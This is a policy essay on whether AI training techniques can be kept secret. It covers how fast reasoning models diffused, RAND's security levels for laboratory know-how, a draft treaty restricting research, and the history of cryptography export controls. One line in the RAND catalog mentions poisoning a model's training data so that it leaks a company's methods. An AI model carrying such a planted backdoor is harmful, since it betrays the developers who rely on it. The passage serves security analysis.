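On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, but it did not publish the training details and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on November 20. On January 20, 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, it released DeepSeek-R1, with downloadable weights and a paper describing the training.

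Others began reproducing DeepSeek's technique within days. On January 24, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, announced TinyZero, which reproduced the basic effect in a small model on a number puzzle for less than $30. By January 28, the model-hosting company Hugging Face had begun Open-R1, a project to rebuild the code and data that DeepSeek had not released. By May, Zuo, Zhao and their colleagues had published versions of the technique that worked without being given correct answers.

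How long this secret lasted depends on the starting date. R1 appeared about four months after o1, but 14 months after Reuters reported on an OpenAI reasoning project called Q* in November 2023. DeepSeek may also have been working on the idea before o1 appeared, or may have learned something from the answers of OpenAI's models. The dates are not enough to tell whether DeepSeek discovered the technique independently, imitated OpenAI or benefited from a leak.

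A technique can become public through a company outside the originating country's control. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of key open-weight models, which anyone can download. Eight of the nine releases it lists after R1, up to August 2026, came from Chinese companies.

Researchers have used several methods to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2025 estimate of about three months on average. By May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months, using an index that combines many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. On December 3, 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

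The gap is wider on some tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model matched the hacking scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag across 17 benchmarks of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train toward public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

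All of these estimates compare finished models, which differ in data, chips and staff as well as technique. A laboratory that learns of a method still needs time to train and release a model, so the method may have spread in less time than the measured lag. It may also have taken longer, because the leading companies have models they have not released and a rival may catch up without discovering a particular secret. Stricter secrecy might lengthen the lag, since some of the catching up relies on published papers and perhaps on leaks, but nobody has measured how much longer it would take without them.

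### RAND's study of laboratory secrets

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organization RAND, is the most detailed account of how a company might protect its techniques. It defines an "algorithmic insight" as any new technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, whether in original training, fine-tuning or running the finished model. It emphasizes techniques for fine-tuning and running models because a small team could use them to strengthen a public base model without paying for full training.

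How easily an insight leaks depends on how complicated it is, how many people need it for their work, where it is stored and whether outsiders can infer it from a product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of a concept that others can easily notice and reverse-engineer, which fits the history of o1. A minor adjustment to training may leave no visible trace. The most valuable insights are not always the hardest to steal. The central idea of the transformer, for example, is short enough to explain in a conversation.

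The study relies largely on the judgment of 20 specialists in AI research and security who took part in a workshop in May 2025, ten in San Francisco and ten remotely. For each method of attack, the participants answered yes or no on whether attackers of different strengths could carry it out and whether defenders could reduce the risk. The RAND team combined the answers into scores on a five-point scale, then compared the attack and defense scores to see where a proposed set of protections was too weak or stronger than necessary.

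The resulting catalog contains 44 attack methods in nine categories, most of them taken from RAND's 2024 study of model weights. Six are new, and most of these involve watching or listening to people: drawing an insight out of someone in conversation, recruiting or questioning former employees, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and conducting surveillance from inside or outside the building. Another of the six is poisoning training data so that a model later reveals what it has learned about the company's methods.

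The experts judged several attacks feasible even for amateurs, including exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. They were most concerned about human intelligence gathering, which includes bribery, extortion and listening to employees who talk too freely at conferences.

The study proposes five levels of security, each meant for a stronger attacker than the last. Each level builds on the levels below it and on the corresponding protections for weights.

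| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources | Some added protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection; private AI systems for internal tests |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Encrypted devices; need-to-know sharing; exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | About ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Formal compartments; labeled documents; no personal devices; monitoring of staff behavior |
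| 4 | Leading state hacking group | About 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Isolated networks; two-person access; travel rules; review of publications |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by a leading state | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Security-cleared staff; no remote work; housing on site |

The main defense is compartmentalization, dividing information so that few people know a whole secret and nobody knows every secret. At level 2, this is an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know. Level 3 adds named compartments with lists of authorized people, and level 4 adds encryption between compartments, so that even a planted employee should see only one area. At level 5, nobody who works in one of the most sensitive compartments may work in another.

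Limiting what each researcher can see is awkward for AI research, where progress often comes from combining ideas. An engineer who changes the training data may need to know how the reward works, and a colleague who could spot a mistake may not have permission to see it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect level 3 to slow work noticeably and levels 4 and 5 to change how a company operates. Some of the measures would take years to put in place and might require government help.

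Under RAND's earlier framework, weights stay on servers and off laptops from security level 2 upward, which rules out many kinds of theft. A company can't protect its researchers' knowledge this way, because they carry it in their heads. A stolen insight may also be worth more to a capable thief than one model's weights, because it can improve every model the thief trains. A company might still reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

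Expert judgment is useful here because intelligence services do not publish their methods and companies rarely describe thefts in detail. People who have attacked or defended such systems can say which attack routes are plausible and which protections would disrupt ordinary work, but not how likely a given laboratory is to lose a given technique this year. A score based on yes-or-no answers from 20 people looks more precise than it is, and the study did not test its highest levels against a real attack.

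The experts agreed most about levels 1 and 2, where the measures are cheap and familiar. At the higher levels, some specialists in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work thought them essential. The experts largely agreed that strict secrecy would be effective and expensive, but disagreed about whether protecting the secrets was worth the cost. RAND did not try to resolve this disagreement, because it did not estimate the harm from particular thefts or how soon others would make the same discoveries.

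### The case for state-backed secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for government protection in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that American laboratories were protecting their secrets little better than ordinary startups while inventing the methods that would lead to human-level AI. He estimated that methods improved by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of 3.2, close to the rate Ho and colleagues measured. At that rate, a few years of secret progress could provide as much advantage as a far larger stock of chips. He thought no private company could hold off the Chinese intelligence services alone, so he expected the US government to take charge of a national project by 2027 or 2028.

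*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists secrecy as a possible tool for slowing AI development. If the leading groups neither published nor leaked their methods, outsiders would have only what the open-source community discovered, which Scher suggests might be several months behind. Scher describes this as only an initial delay, partly because the secrets are often very small.

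Secrecy may not work, for two reasons. First, the knowledge needed to build capable models may already be too widespread. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that it is, and that stopping its spread would take unprecedented international coordination. The paper favors preparing society to withstand misuse instead. Second, several companies may know the same technique, and strict security at one does little to prevent leaks at the others. For example, if five companies know a technique and each independently has a 10% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one leaks it that year is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

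In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang support strong security for model weights but argue that a national crash program to build superintelligence would alarm rival states and invite sabotage. Secrecy could increase that risk, because a rival that cannot see what a project is doing may assume the worst. Secrecy also keeps a method from outside researchers who might find its flaws.

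Much of the disagreement is about how close the technology is and how decisive it would be. Even level 5 might be justified if a few months' lead could settle a contest between great powers. But if rivals can make the same discoveries within a year and little happens in the meantime, the restrictions mostly hurt the laboratory that adopts them. Either way, this kind of control depends on the company's cooperation. A government can offer vetting, secure buildings and warnings about spies, or it can ask for restraint, as the US National Security Agency reportedly did over cryptography research in 2026.

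### A treaty to restrict research

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, goes much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress toward AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The halt might last for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

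Limits on computing power alone would lose their effect over time if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues assume that the number of operations needed for a given result falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10^24 operations today would need fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, which would put it below the monitoring threshold. A single invention could shorten that time. They cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the transformer alone cut the computing power needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

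Gundlach and colleagues' findings weaken the first part of this argument. If most past gains appeared only in large runs, small runs will not catch up as quickly as the threefold rate implies, though a sudden breakthrough is still possible.

The treaty would therefore restrict research as well. The restrictions would cover improvements to general-purpose training that would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing power needed. They would also cover methods for spreading training across many unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. An international technical body would decide which restricted research to prohibit and which to allow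 under monitoring, and could revise those decisions as the field changed.

This definition depends on results, so researchers may not know in advance whether it covers their work. The label-free methods described earlier would be hard to classify, because officials would have to decide whether drawing out a base model's existing abilities counts as progress toward superintelligence. Scher's later paper concedes that the effects of research are inherently difficult to predict.

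Verification would focus on people. Scher and colleagues count about 2,700 named contributors to six prominent models or model families and estimate that the top companies employ around 5,000 researchers. Tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, but far fewer could advance the best models. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers in sensitive fields, track their job changes and place auditors in some organizations. Inspectors would also check medium-sized training runs for unfamiliar methods, since a new algorithm would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. Whistleblowers would receive legal protection and an offer of asylum.

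The treaty's executive council could order an inspection if there were credible evidence of a violation, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council must decide by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so the draft's wording apparently allows either to block an inspection of its own sites.

Scher followed the draft with a catalog of 28 ways to verify research restrictions, from automated code review to sting operations. The evidence in the paper that most challenges verification comes from Peter Barnett, a co-author of the treaty, who studied the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide, which Scher considers too little to detect reliably. The treaty would let anyone own twice that many H100s without monitoring. The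 fine-tuning experiments described earlier would be even harder to detect, because training an 8-billion-parameter model on 950 million tokens takes about 5 × 10^19 operations, 1/200 of the monitoring threshold.

Imperfect enforcement could still cause a long delay. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, because most companies and scientists obey the law and investors would leave. If progress slowed in proportion, then at 10% the hundredfold fall in computing needs would take about 42 years instead of four. Scher calls the estimate speculative, and progress may slow less than that because the people who carried on might be a state's best researchers, working together in secret.

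The treaty would impose a heavy burden. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, since a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave ten people or fewer with unmatched power. This argument persuades only people who already expect superintelligence fairly soon, because to anyone who doubts it, the treaty would mean surveillance and lost research in exchange for protection against a remote danger. Scher and colleagues also accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government was concerned enough in 2025 to agree to the treaty.

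The verification plan also depends on human researchers remaining scarce. Companies are trying to automate AI research, and Scher expects AI systems to do much of it, perhaps all, by the time any treaty takes effect. Governments could then no longer rely on interviewing a few thousand engineers, because a capable research model can be copied onto any suitable chips. Scher regards secret data centers as the hardest problem because they could run both the experiments and the AI systems that design them.

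## The record of cryptography export controls

No government has adopted a treaty like that one, but the United States spent decades trying to control encryption, another technique that people can write down and send to each other. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The scrambling method is an algorithm that often fits on a few printed pages, and a company can build it into a product such as a web browser. American export law covered both algorithms and products, but it affected products far more.

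### Encryption on the munitions list

For most of the Cold War, armies, diplomats and spies were almost the only customers for encryption. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, describe how the US government classed all encryption as munitions, regardless of its strength or purpose. Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line. When the paper came out, he and Landau both worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems, which had a commercial interest in easier exports.

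The fullest review of the policy from the time is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which Congress requested. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had security clearances and could examine the classified arguments. The committee found that the controls were mainly meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government watch and influence what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would gradually lose access to foreign communications, so by their own standard the policy could succeed without being permanent.

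Munitions were much harder to export than goods on the Commerce Control List. The State Department had no deadline for deciding on a license, could refuse one on very general grounds, and did not have to consider whether the customer could buy an equivalent product elsewhere. Exporters could not challenge a refusal in court. The rules covered "technical data" as well as products, so they applied to algorithms. The State Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, even claimed control over software that contained no encryption if a customer could plug some in.

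By the late 1970s, knowledge of cryptography was spreading beyond the government's control. In 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an algorithm that anyone could read, and academics were publishing their work on public-key cryptography. The NSA tried to gain some control over that research, as the next section describes. According to Diffie and Landau, the government soon realized that it could not control research and publication, but could still use export law to limit which products people used.

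### Forty bits

The strength of an encryption product depends partly on the length of its key, which is a string of zeros and ones, or bits. An attacker who knows the algorithm can try every possible key, a method known as brute force. Each additional bit doubles the work:

time to try every key = 2^(number of bits) ÷ keys tested per second

In 1992 the government and the software industry agreed on quick approval for mass-market products with keys of no more than 40 bits. The products had to use one of two algorithms from RSA Data Security. To check compliance, the State Department gave the manufacturer test data and a key, then compared the product's output with the correct result.

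Forty-bit keys did not stay secure for long, if they ever were. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to find a 40-bit key in eight days, after searching slightly more than half of the possible keys. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also took eight days to find one, using a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys per second. The table compares that speed with a hypothetical machine that tests a trillion keys per second, assuming that keys of every length take equally long to test.

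| Key length | Possible keys | Time for all keys at 830,000 per second | Time for all keys at a trillion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 15 days | 1.1 seconds |
| 56 bits (DES) | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2,750 years | 20 hours |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 700,000 years | 214 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.3 × 10^25 years | 1.1 × 10^19 years |

On average, an attacker finds the key halfway through the search, so the expected times are half as long. Faster computers make little difference at 128 bits, because even the imaginary machine would take hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe.

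The National Research Council could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. The NSA had reason to dislike the limit. Diffie and Landau point out that an interception system has a fraction of a second to check whether a message is worth recording, and even weak encryption prevents that check. If a few percent of the world's messages had used 40-bit keys, the NSA would have had trouble sorting them, although it could have broken any one of them easily.

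Key length gave regulators a number they could check before a product was sold, which they would not have for a training technique. Even with this advantage, the 40-bit limit allowed only encryption that a student could break four years later.

### PGP and the printed book

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer who was new to cryptography, released a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). It combined several well-known methods and used keys far longer than the export rules permitted. Copies soon appeared abroad. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year, but in January 1996 the government dropped the case without charging Zimmermann or giving a reason.

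In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. It used a typeface designed for scanning, so a reader overseas could scan the pages, correct any errors and compile the text into a working program. The government did not try to stop the book. Diffie and Landau suggest that the government dropped the case because of the book, since a trial would have raised free speech questions. Their evidence is mainly the timing, and the difficulty of proving who sent the program abroad could also explain the decision. In 1997 Zimmermann's company exported the source code of a newer version as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned to release an international edition.

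The government exempted printed source code from export control but still claimed control over the same code in electronic form. Someone with a scanner could convert the printed code back to electronic form in a few days. This would be even easier with AI training methods, because a ten-kilobyte fine-tuning script would fill about four printed pages, while PGP's source code filled hundreds.

The rules for electronic copies were also unclear. When an American put a program on a website and a foreigner downloaded it, no published rule established whether the upload or the download was the export. The National Research Council found a 1994 State Department letter that seemed to allow posting if the server admitted only users in the United States and Canada, or if the program sat in a directory whose name changed every few minutes. In the second case, a public notice would give the directory's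 current name and state that the software was for American and Canadian use only, so a foreigner who ignored the notice could still download the program.

### How the controls ended

Software companies complained that the rules reduced their sales, but nobody knew by how much. One industry survey put known losses in 1993 at $160 million, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, estimated that $6 billion to $9 billion in revenue was at risk. The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. A foreign customer who expected a long wait for a license might never contact an American company, so the lost sale would go unrecorded. And when a company lost the sale of a large office program because the program's encryption was too weak, it was unclear whether to count the value of the whole program or only of the encryption.

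The US government tried to offer stronger encryption while keeping the ability to decrypt messages. In 1993 it proposed Clipper, an 80-bit system in which federal agencies would hold the decryption keys. Few customers wanted it. In November 1996, President Clinton removed most commercial encryption from the munitions list and put it under the Commerce Department's control. The new rules, which took effect on December 30, let companies export 56-bit products during 1997 and 1998 if they promised to develop "key recovery", another way for the authorities to obtain keys. Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997) reported that almost nobody outside government was happy with the rules. American computer companies earned 50% to 60% of their revenue abroad, and many foreign customers did not want software that the US government could unlock.

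The Clinton administration dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products in September 1998. By then, many customers considered 128 bits standard. The administration also persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to exempt mass-market products from control only if their keys were no longer than 64 bits. But European governments became less cooperative after a report to the European Parliament described Echelon, an American-led interception network that many Europeans suspected was used for commercial spying.

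In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it. On September 16, before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would make similar changes itself. By doing so, the administration avoided a law that would have reduced the president's power over exports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the plan allowed companies, after a technical review, to export encryption of any key length to most customers outside countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism.

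The new rules came out on January 14, 2000. Widely sold "retail" products needed one government review, which was supposed to take no more than 30 days. For other products, the rules depended mainly on whether the buyer was a foreign government or a private customer. That June, the European Union freed trade in encryption among its members and close partners, and in July the United States responded by ending license requirements for the same countries.

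Diffie and Landau attribute the reversal partly to the internet, which increased demand for encryption and made software harder to contain, and partly to open-source software, which programmers in many countries write together and share freely. Americans could export an open-source operating system without encryption, and foreign programmers could then add the encryption. The armed forces also wanted to save money by buying commercial software, which would be secure enough only if companies had a reason to build in strong encryption. Finally, a lawsuit by Daniel Bernstein, discussed later, could have ended with a ruling that the controls on source code were unconstitutional.

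### What still applies

A Department of Commerce report from 2007 describes the system that resulted. After a single technical review, exporters could send most commercial encryption products anywhere except a few embargoed countries. They still needed a license to sell some foreign governments high-end network equipment, commercial source code or products customized for government use. The current rules are broadly similar and still restrict the equipment that protects a country's main communication networks, which are the principal targets of American interception.

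Encryption source code does not automatically qualify for the general exemption for published information. Under the 2000 rules, anyone who posted such code online had to tell the government where to find it, but did not have to wait for permission. In March 2021 BIS removed this requirement for most published encryption code but kept it for "non-standard" cryptography, which covers proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognized standards body has approved.

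Diffie and Landau thought the notices served little purpose, because intelligence agencies presumably watched the web anyway. They also suspected that the requirement violated the right to publish. A similar rule for AI training methods could help officials follow developments and would burden researchers far less than a license requirement, but it would not delay foreign laboratories' access to the methods.

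### Counting foreign products

Critics of the controls argued that foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere. The best-known evidence is *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey led by George Washington University. It found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than an earlier survey had found in December 1997. The researchers asked for information on internet mailing lists and newsgroups, searched the web, and consulted magazines and buyers' guides. They searched for three weeks, so they probably missed many products.

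At least 167 of the 805 products, or 21%, used algorithms that allowed keys longer than the 56 bits of DES. Americans for Computer Privacy helped pay for the research, and two of the researchers worked for Network Associates, which sold encryption software. The sponsors had an interest in a large number, though that does not make the count wrong.

A count of products doesn't measure how many people used them or how well they worked. The company Trusted Information Systems began the earlier survey in 1993. By the time the National Research Council examined its material, the company had collected brochures for more than 800 products but had obtained fewer than 10% of the products themselves. The council's committee found serious weaknesses in several foreign products just by reading the brochures and manuals. One British program treated capital and small letters as the same and advised users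 to choose a key of at least six letters or digits. There are only 2.2 billion six-character keys of this kind, and the MIT student's computer could have tried them all in about 44 minutes. American software was not necessarily better. A magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography got into files protected by four of eight popular American programs in under two hours.

Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the exercise after most of the controls had ended. They asked readers of Bruce Schneier's security blog and newsletter to submit products, then searched app stores, code-sharing sites and published lists. They found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States, and saw no difference in advertised strength between American and foreign products. They were mainly concerned with a proposal to make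 American companies build in access for the police, rather than with export controls, and concluded that criminals could easily switch to foreign products.

Schneier and colleagues also write that the 1999 survey showed that export controls on encryption products "did nothing to reduce their availability around the world". The survey could not have shown this, because it counted the products that existed under the controls but could not count those that would have existed without them. Another problem is that the number of foreign products was lower in 2016 than in 1999, although the controls had largely ended in between. Schneier and colleagues attribute the decline to the internet, which lets one product reach customers everywhere. The American share of known products also fell, from 59% in December 1997 to 35% in 2016. The surveys used different methods, so these changes are weak evidence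 about export policy, but they suggest that the number of products is a poor measure of what the controls achieved.

### Weak ciphers in 2015

Many websites still accepted export-grade encryption 15 years after the rules changed. The 1992 agreement had limited the key that scrambles a message to 40 bits, and had set a 512-bit limit for the public-key step in which two computers agree on that key. Public-key methods need much longer keys for the same security, and by 2015 researchers could break 512-bit keys.

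*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) described an attack called Logjam. It exploits Diffie–Hellman, in which two computers create a shared secret by exchanging the results of calculations with a large prime number. An attacker who controls part of the network changes a browser's request for strong encryption into a request for the export version. If the server still supports that version, it replies with a 512-bit prime. The browser does not notice the substitution, and the attacker works out the secret and can read the connection.

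Most of the work in breaking the 512-bit exchange depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do it in advance and reuse it against every server with the same prime. Adrian and colleagues found that 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular web domains still accepted export-grade Diffie–Hellman. A single advance calculation for the most common prime made it possible to attack about 80% of those servers. FREAK, an attack disclosed two months before Logjam, exploited leftover support for export-grade RSA, another public-key method, as Bassill explained in a blog post.

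These attacks are evidence that export controls can burden people other than their targets. Servers had needed the weak option to communicate with exported browsers, and many operators never switched it off. Attackers could use it against anyone who visited their sites, including Americans. The measurements also show that the controls affected ordinary products worldwide. They do not show whether any government or criminal that the NSA wanted to monitor used weaker encryption as a result.

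### What the controls achieved

People who say the controls stopped nobody can cite PGP, the foreign products and several legal ways around the rules. An American company could sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which would add the encryption and resell it. RSA Data Security announced a partnership to fund Chinese government scientists developing new encryption software. The major powers designed their own systems, and the National Research Council found that some foreign targets of American intelligence already used practically unbreakable encryption.

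Diffie and Landau opposed the export controls, but they thought the United States had succeeded in using them to keep encryption from becoming widespread for forty of the fifty years it tried. They emphasized the effect on mass-market software. Security works best when a company builds it in from the beginning, and selling two versions of a program is expensive. American companies made about half their sales abroad, so many of them sold everyone the version they could export.

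Export controls weakened the encryption that many Americans used. American law did not limit encryption inside the United States, and Netscape sold a boxed version of its browser there with 128-bit encryption. But foreigners could download the free version, so Netscape limited it to 40 bits. The download was more convenient, and far more Americans used it than the boxed version. Microsoft likewise shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which customers in the United States could replace with a stronger one, although many would not bother. Even the FBI told the National Research Council that export controls might have slowed sales of encryption products in the United States.

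Foreign companies did not fill the gap that export controls left in mass-market software. More than half of the world's spending on information technology went to American companies. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no foreign-made general-purpose software with encryption. The hundreds of products in the surveys were mostly separate security tools, which people had to find, install and learn to use. In 2001 the Commerce Department still argued that the remaining controls could be "very effective" because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption.

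These two views conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about determined users and the other about people who use whatever encryption comes with their software. The National Research Council made a similar distinction, concluding that export controls could slow the spread of products but "cannot contain the diffusion of knowledge". It recommended relaxing the controls gradually, beginning with easy export for products that used 56-bit DES, and keeping some in place to give the intelligence agencies time to adjust.

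The relative success of export controls on cryptography products does little to help a government that wants to control training techniques. A company that buys office software may accept weak encryption because it comes with the program. An AI laboratory that wants a better training method has engineers who read papers, test ideas and write their own code, much like the governments that designed their own ciphers. The United States also lacks the market position it had in the 1990s, since Chinese companies now release many of the leading open-weight models. The history is more encouraging for controls on products that a few companies supply, such as advanced chips or access to the strongest closed models.

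It is unclear how much the controls slowed the adoption of encryption. Few people used it abroad, but few used it in the United States either, where it was legal at any strength. The National Research Council thought that export controls and a lack of interest in security probably both contributed to the low use, but it could not estimate how much either contributed. For much of the forty years that Diffie and Landau count as a success, there was hardly any civilian demand to suppress. DES became a standard only in 1977, and online shopping began in the mid-1990s. The controls may therefore have held back widespread use for about five years, or for as many as twenty.

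To do better, researchers would need a similar world without the controls, and none of the available comparisons is close enough. US law did not limit encryption within the country, but Americans received many of the same weakened products. Denmark had no encryption export controls of its own, but Danes also relied on American software. Banks used strong encryption under a special exemption, but they received the exemption partly because they already needed encryption more than other customers did.

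Comparing the years before and after 2000 is no easier, because the web, online commerce and computer speeds were all growing. *Encryption and Globalization 15 Years Later*, an article Schneier quoted in July 2026, says that encryption of data in transit became widespread between about 2010 and 2015. If the controls had been the main obstacle, encryption might have spread sooner after 2000. But companies rarely replace software their other systems depend on, so decisions made under the controls may have affected security for years afterward.

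Export controls kept German banks from getting American browsers with the strong encryption they wanted for online banking. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold them a substitute. By September 1998, according to a government advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues quote, Brokat had half of the European internet banking market. These banks could therefore buy a foreign substitute within about four years, which gives a rough idea of the delay for a determined customer.

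## Attempts to stop research before it is published

Academic cryptography was still a small field in the late 1970s, and the NSA knew who most of the researchers were. The agency tried to influence their work before publication, which looked more promising than tracking down copies of a program after they had gone abroad.

### A letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that publishes journals and runs conferences. He warned that papers on encryption might count as technical data under the arms export rules, so authors who shared them with foreigners could need a license. Meyer wrote as a private member, but reporters soon found that he worked for the NSA. The agency denied asking him to write, and a Senate committee that investigated accepted the denial.

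The society left the problem to its authors. Martin Hellman of Stanford University, who had invented public-key cryptography with Diffie, went to a symposium at Cornell University that October with two students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig. Stanford's lawyer had advised that the university could defend a professor more easily than a student, so Hellman presented the students' papers while they stood beside him. At MIT, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had just invented RSA. *Scientific American* had explained RSA in August and offered readers a free copy of the full report. MIT held back thousands of copies while it took legal advice, then mailed them at the end of the year.

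The letter had no legal force and delayed the MIT report by only a few months. A secrecy order is a stronger tool. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a review of the US government's powers over AI, explains that the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the Patent Office use such an order to forbid disclosure of an invention described in a patent application if disclosure would harm national security. An inventor who disobeys can go to prison.

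In April 1978 the Patent Office imposed two such orders at the NSA's request. One covered an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the other a voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle hoped to sell cheaply to the public. Davida's chancellor protested to Washington, and the office withdrew the order on Davida's device in June. Nicolai's group took its complaint to the press and was free to proceed by October.

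In 1987, at the US Army's request, the US patent office ordered Adi Shamir and two colleagues to keep secret a method of proving identity that they had developed in Israel. They had already presented the method at conferences in several countries, so the order had little chance of working, and the office soon withdrew it.

Secrecy orders affect only people who apply for a patent. Davida could have avoided his order by sending a paper to a journal. Fischer and colleagues therefore expect secrecy orders to play a limited role in AI, where researchers often post new results online almost immediately. A company that wants to keep a training technique to itself doesn't need a patent either.

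### Voluntary review

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted a more regular arrangement. In 1980, at the agency's request, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, formed a group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university officials and the NSA's chief lawyer. Hellman and Davida were members. In February 1981 the group proposed a trial system in which authors would send manuscripts to the NSA before publication. The agency would reply promptly and explain any changes it wanted, and an author who disagreed could appeal to an advisory committee. Authors could publish regardless of the outcome. Davida dissented, arguing that the restraints would damage research that the public needed.

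Some researchers took part, and the NSA asked for changes to only a small number of papers. Others sent the agency a copy when they sent one to their colleagues, which kept it informed but gave it little chance to stop publication.

Research grants gave the government another way to influence research. In 1980 the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of American mathematics, told Adleman that it would not pay for part of his work because the NSA wanted to fund it. Adleman objected because an agency that paid for the research might also try to classify it, and the foundation eventually funded it.

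Voluntary review lost importance as the field grew and more of its members worked outside the United States. In 1989, for example, Merkle was working for Xerox, which sent his paper on new encryption methods to the NSA for review. Xerox agreed to the agency's request not to publish it, but copies had already gone to other researchers. One reached John Gilmore, a programmer and civil liberties campaigner who had no agreement with the NSA, and he posted it on the internet that July.

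Fischer and colleagues considered a similar system for AI papers and expected very few researchers to join unless the risks became much more immediate and severe. AI research is also a far larger field than cryptography was in 1981, so reviewers would struggle to keep up unless they looked only at narrow subfields. The government could require review of research it pays for, but Fischer and colleagues expected at least as much resistance to such a requirement.

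American law has one much stronger precedent, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under the act, information about making nuclear weapons is "born classified", which means it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The government relied on atomic secrecy law in its 1979 case against a magazine, *United States v. Progressive*. Fischer and colleagues thought an equivalent law for AI was highly improbable and noted that many legal experts would consider it unconstitutional.

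### How long secrets lasted

Public-key cryptography is a rare case in which historians can measure how long a secret discovery stayed ahead of a public one. By January 1970, James Ellis of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ had shown that two people could in principle communicate secretly without first sharing a key, but he had no practical way to do it. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973 that was essentially RSA. Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, worked out a version of Diffie–Hellman key exchange in 1974. GCHQ revealed this work only in December 1997.

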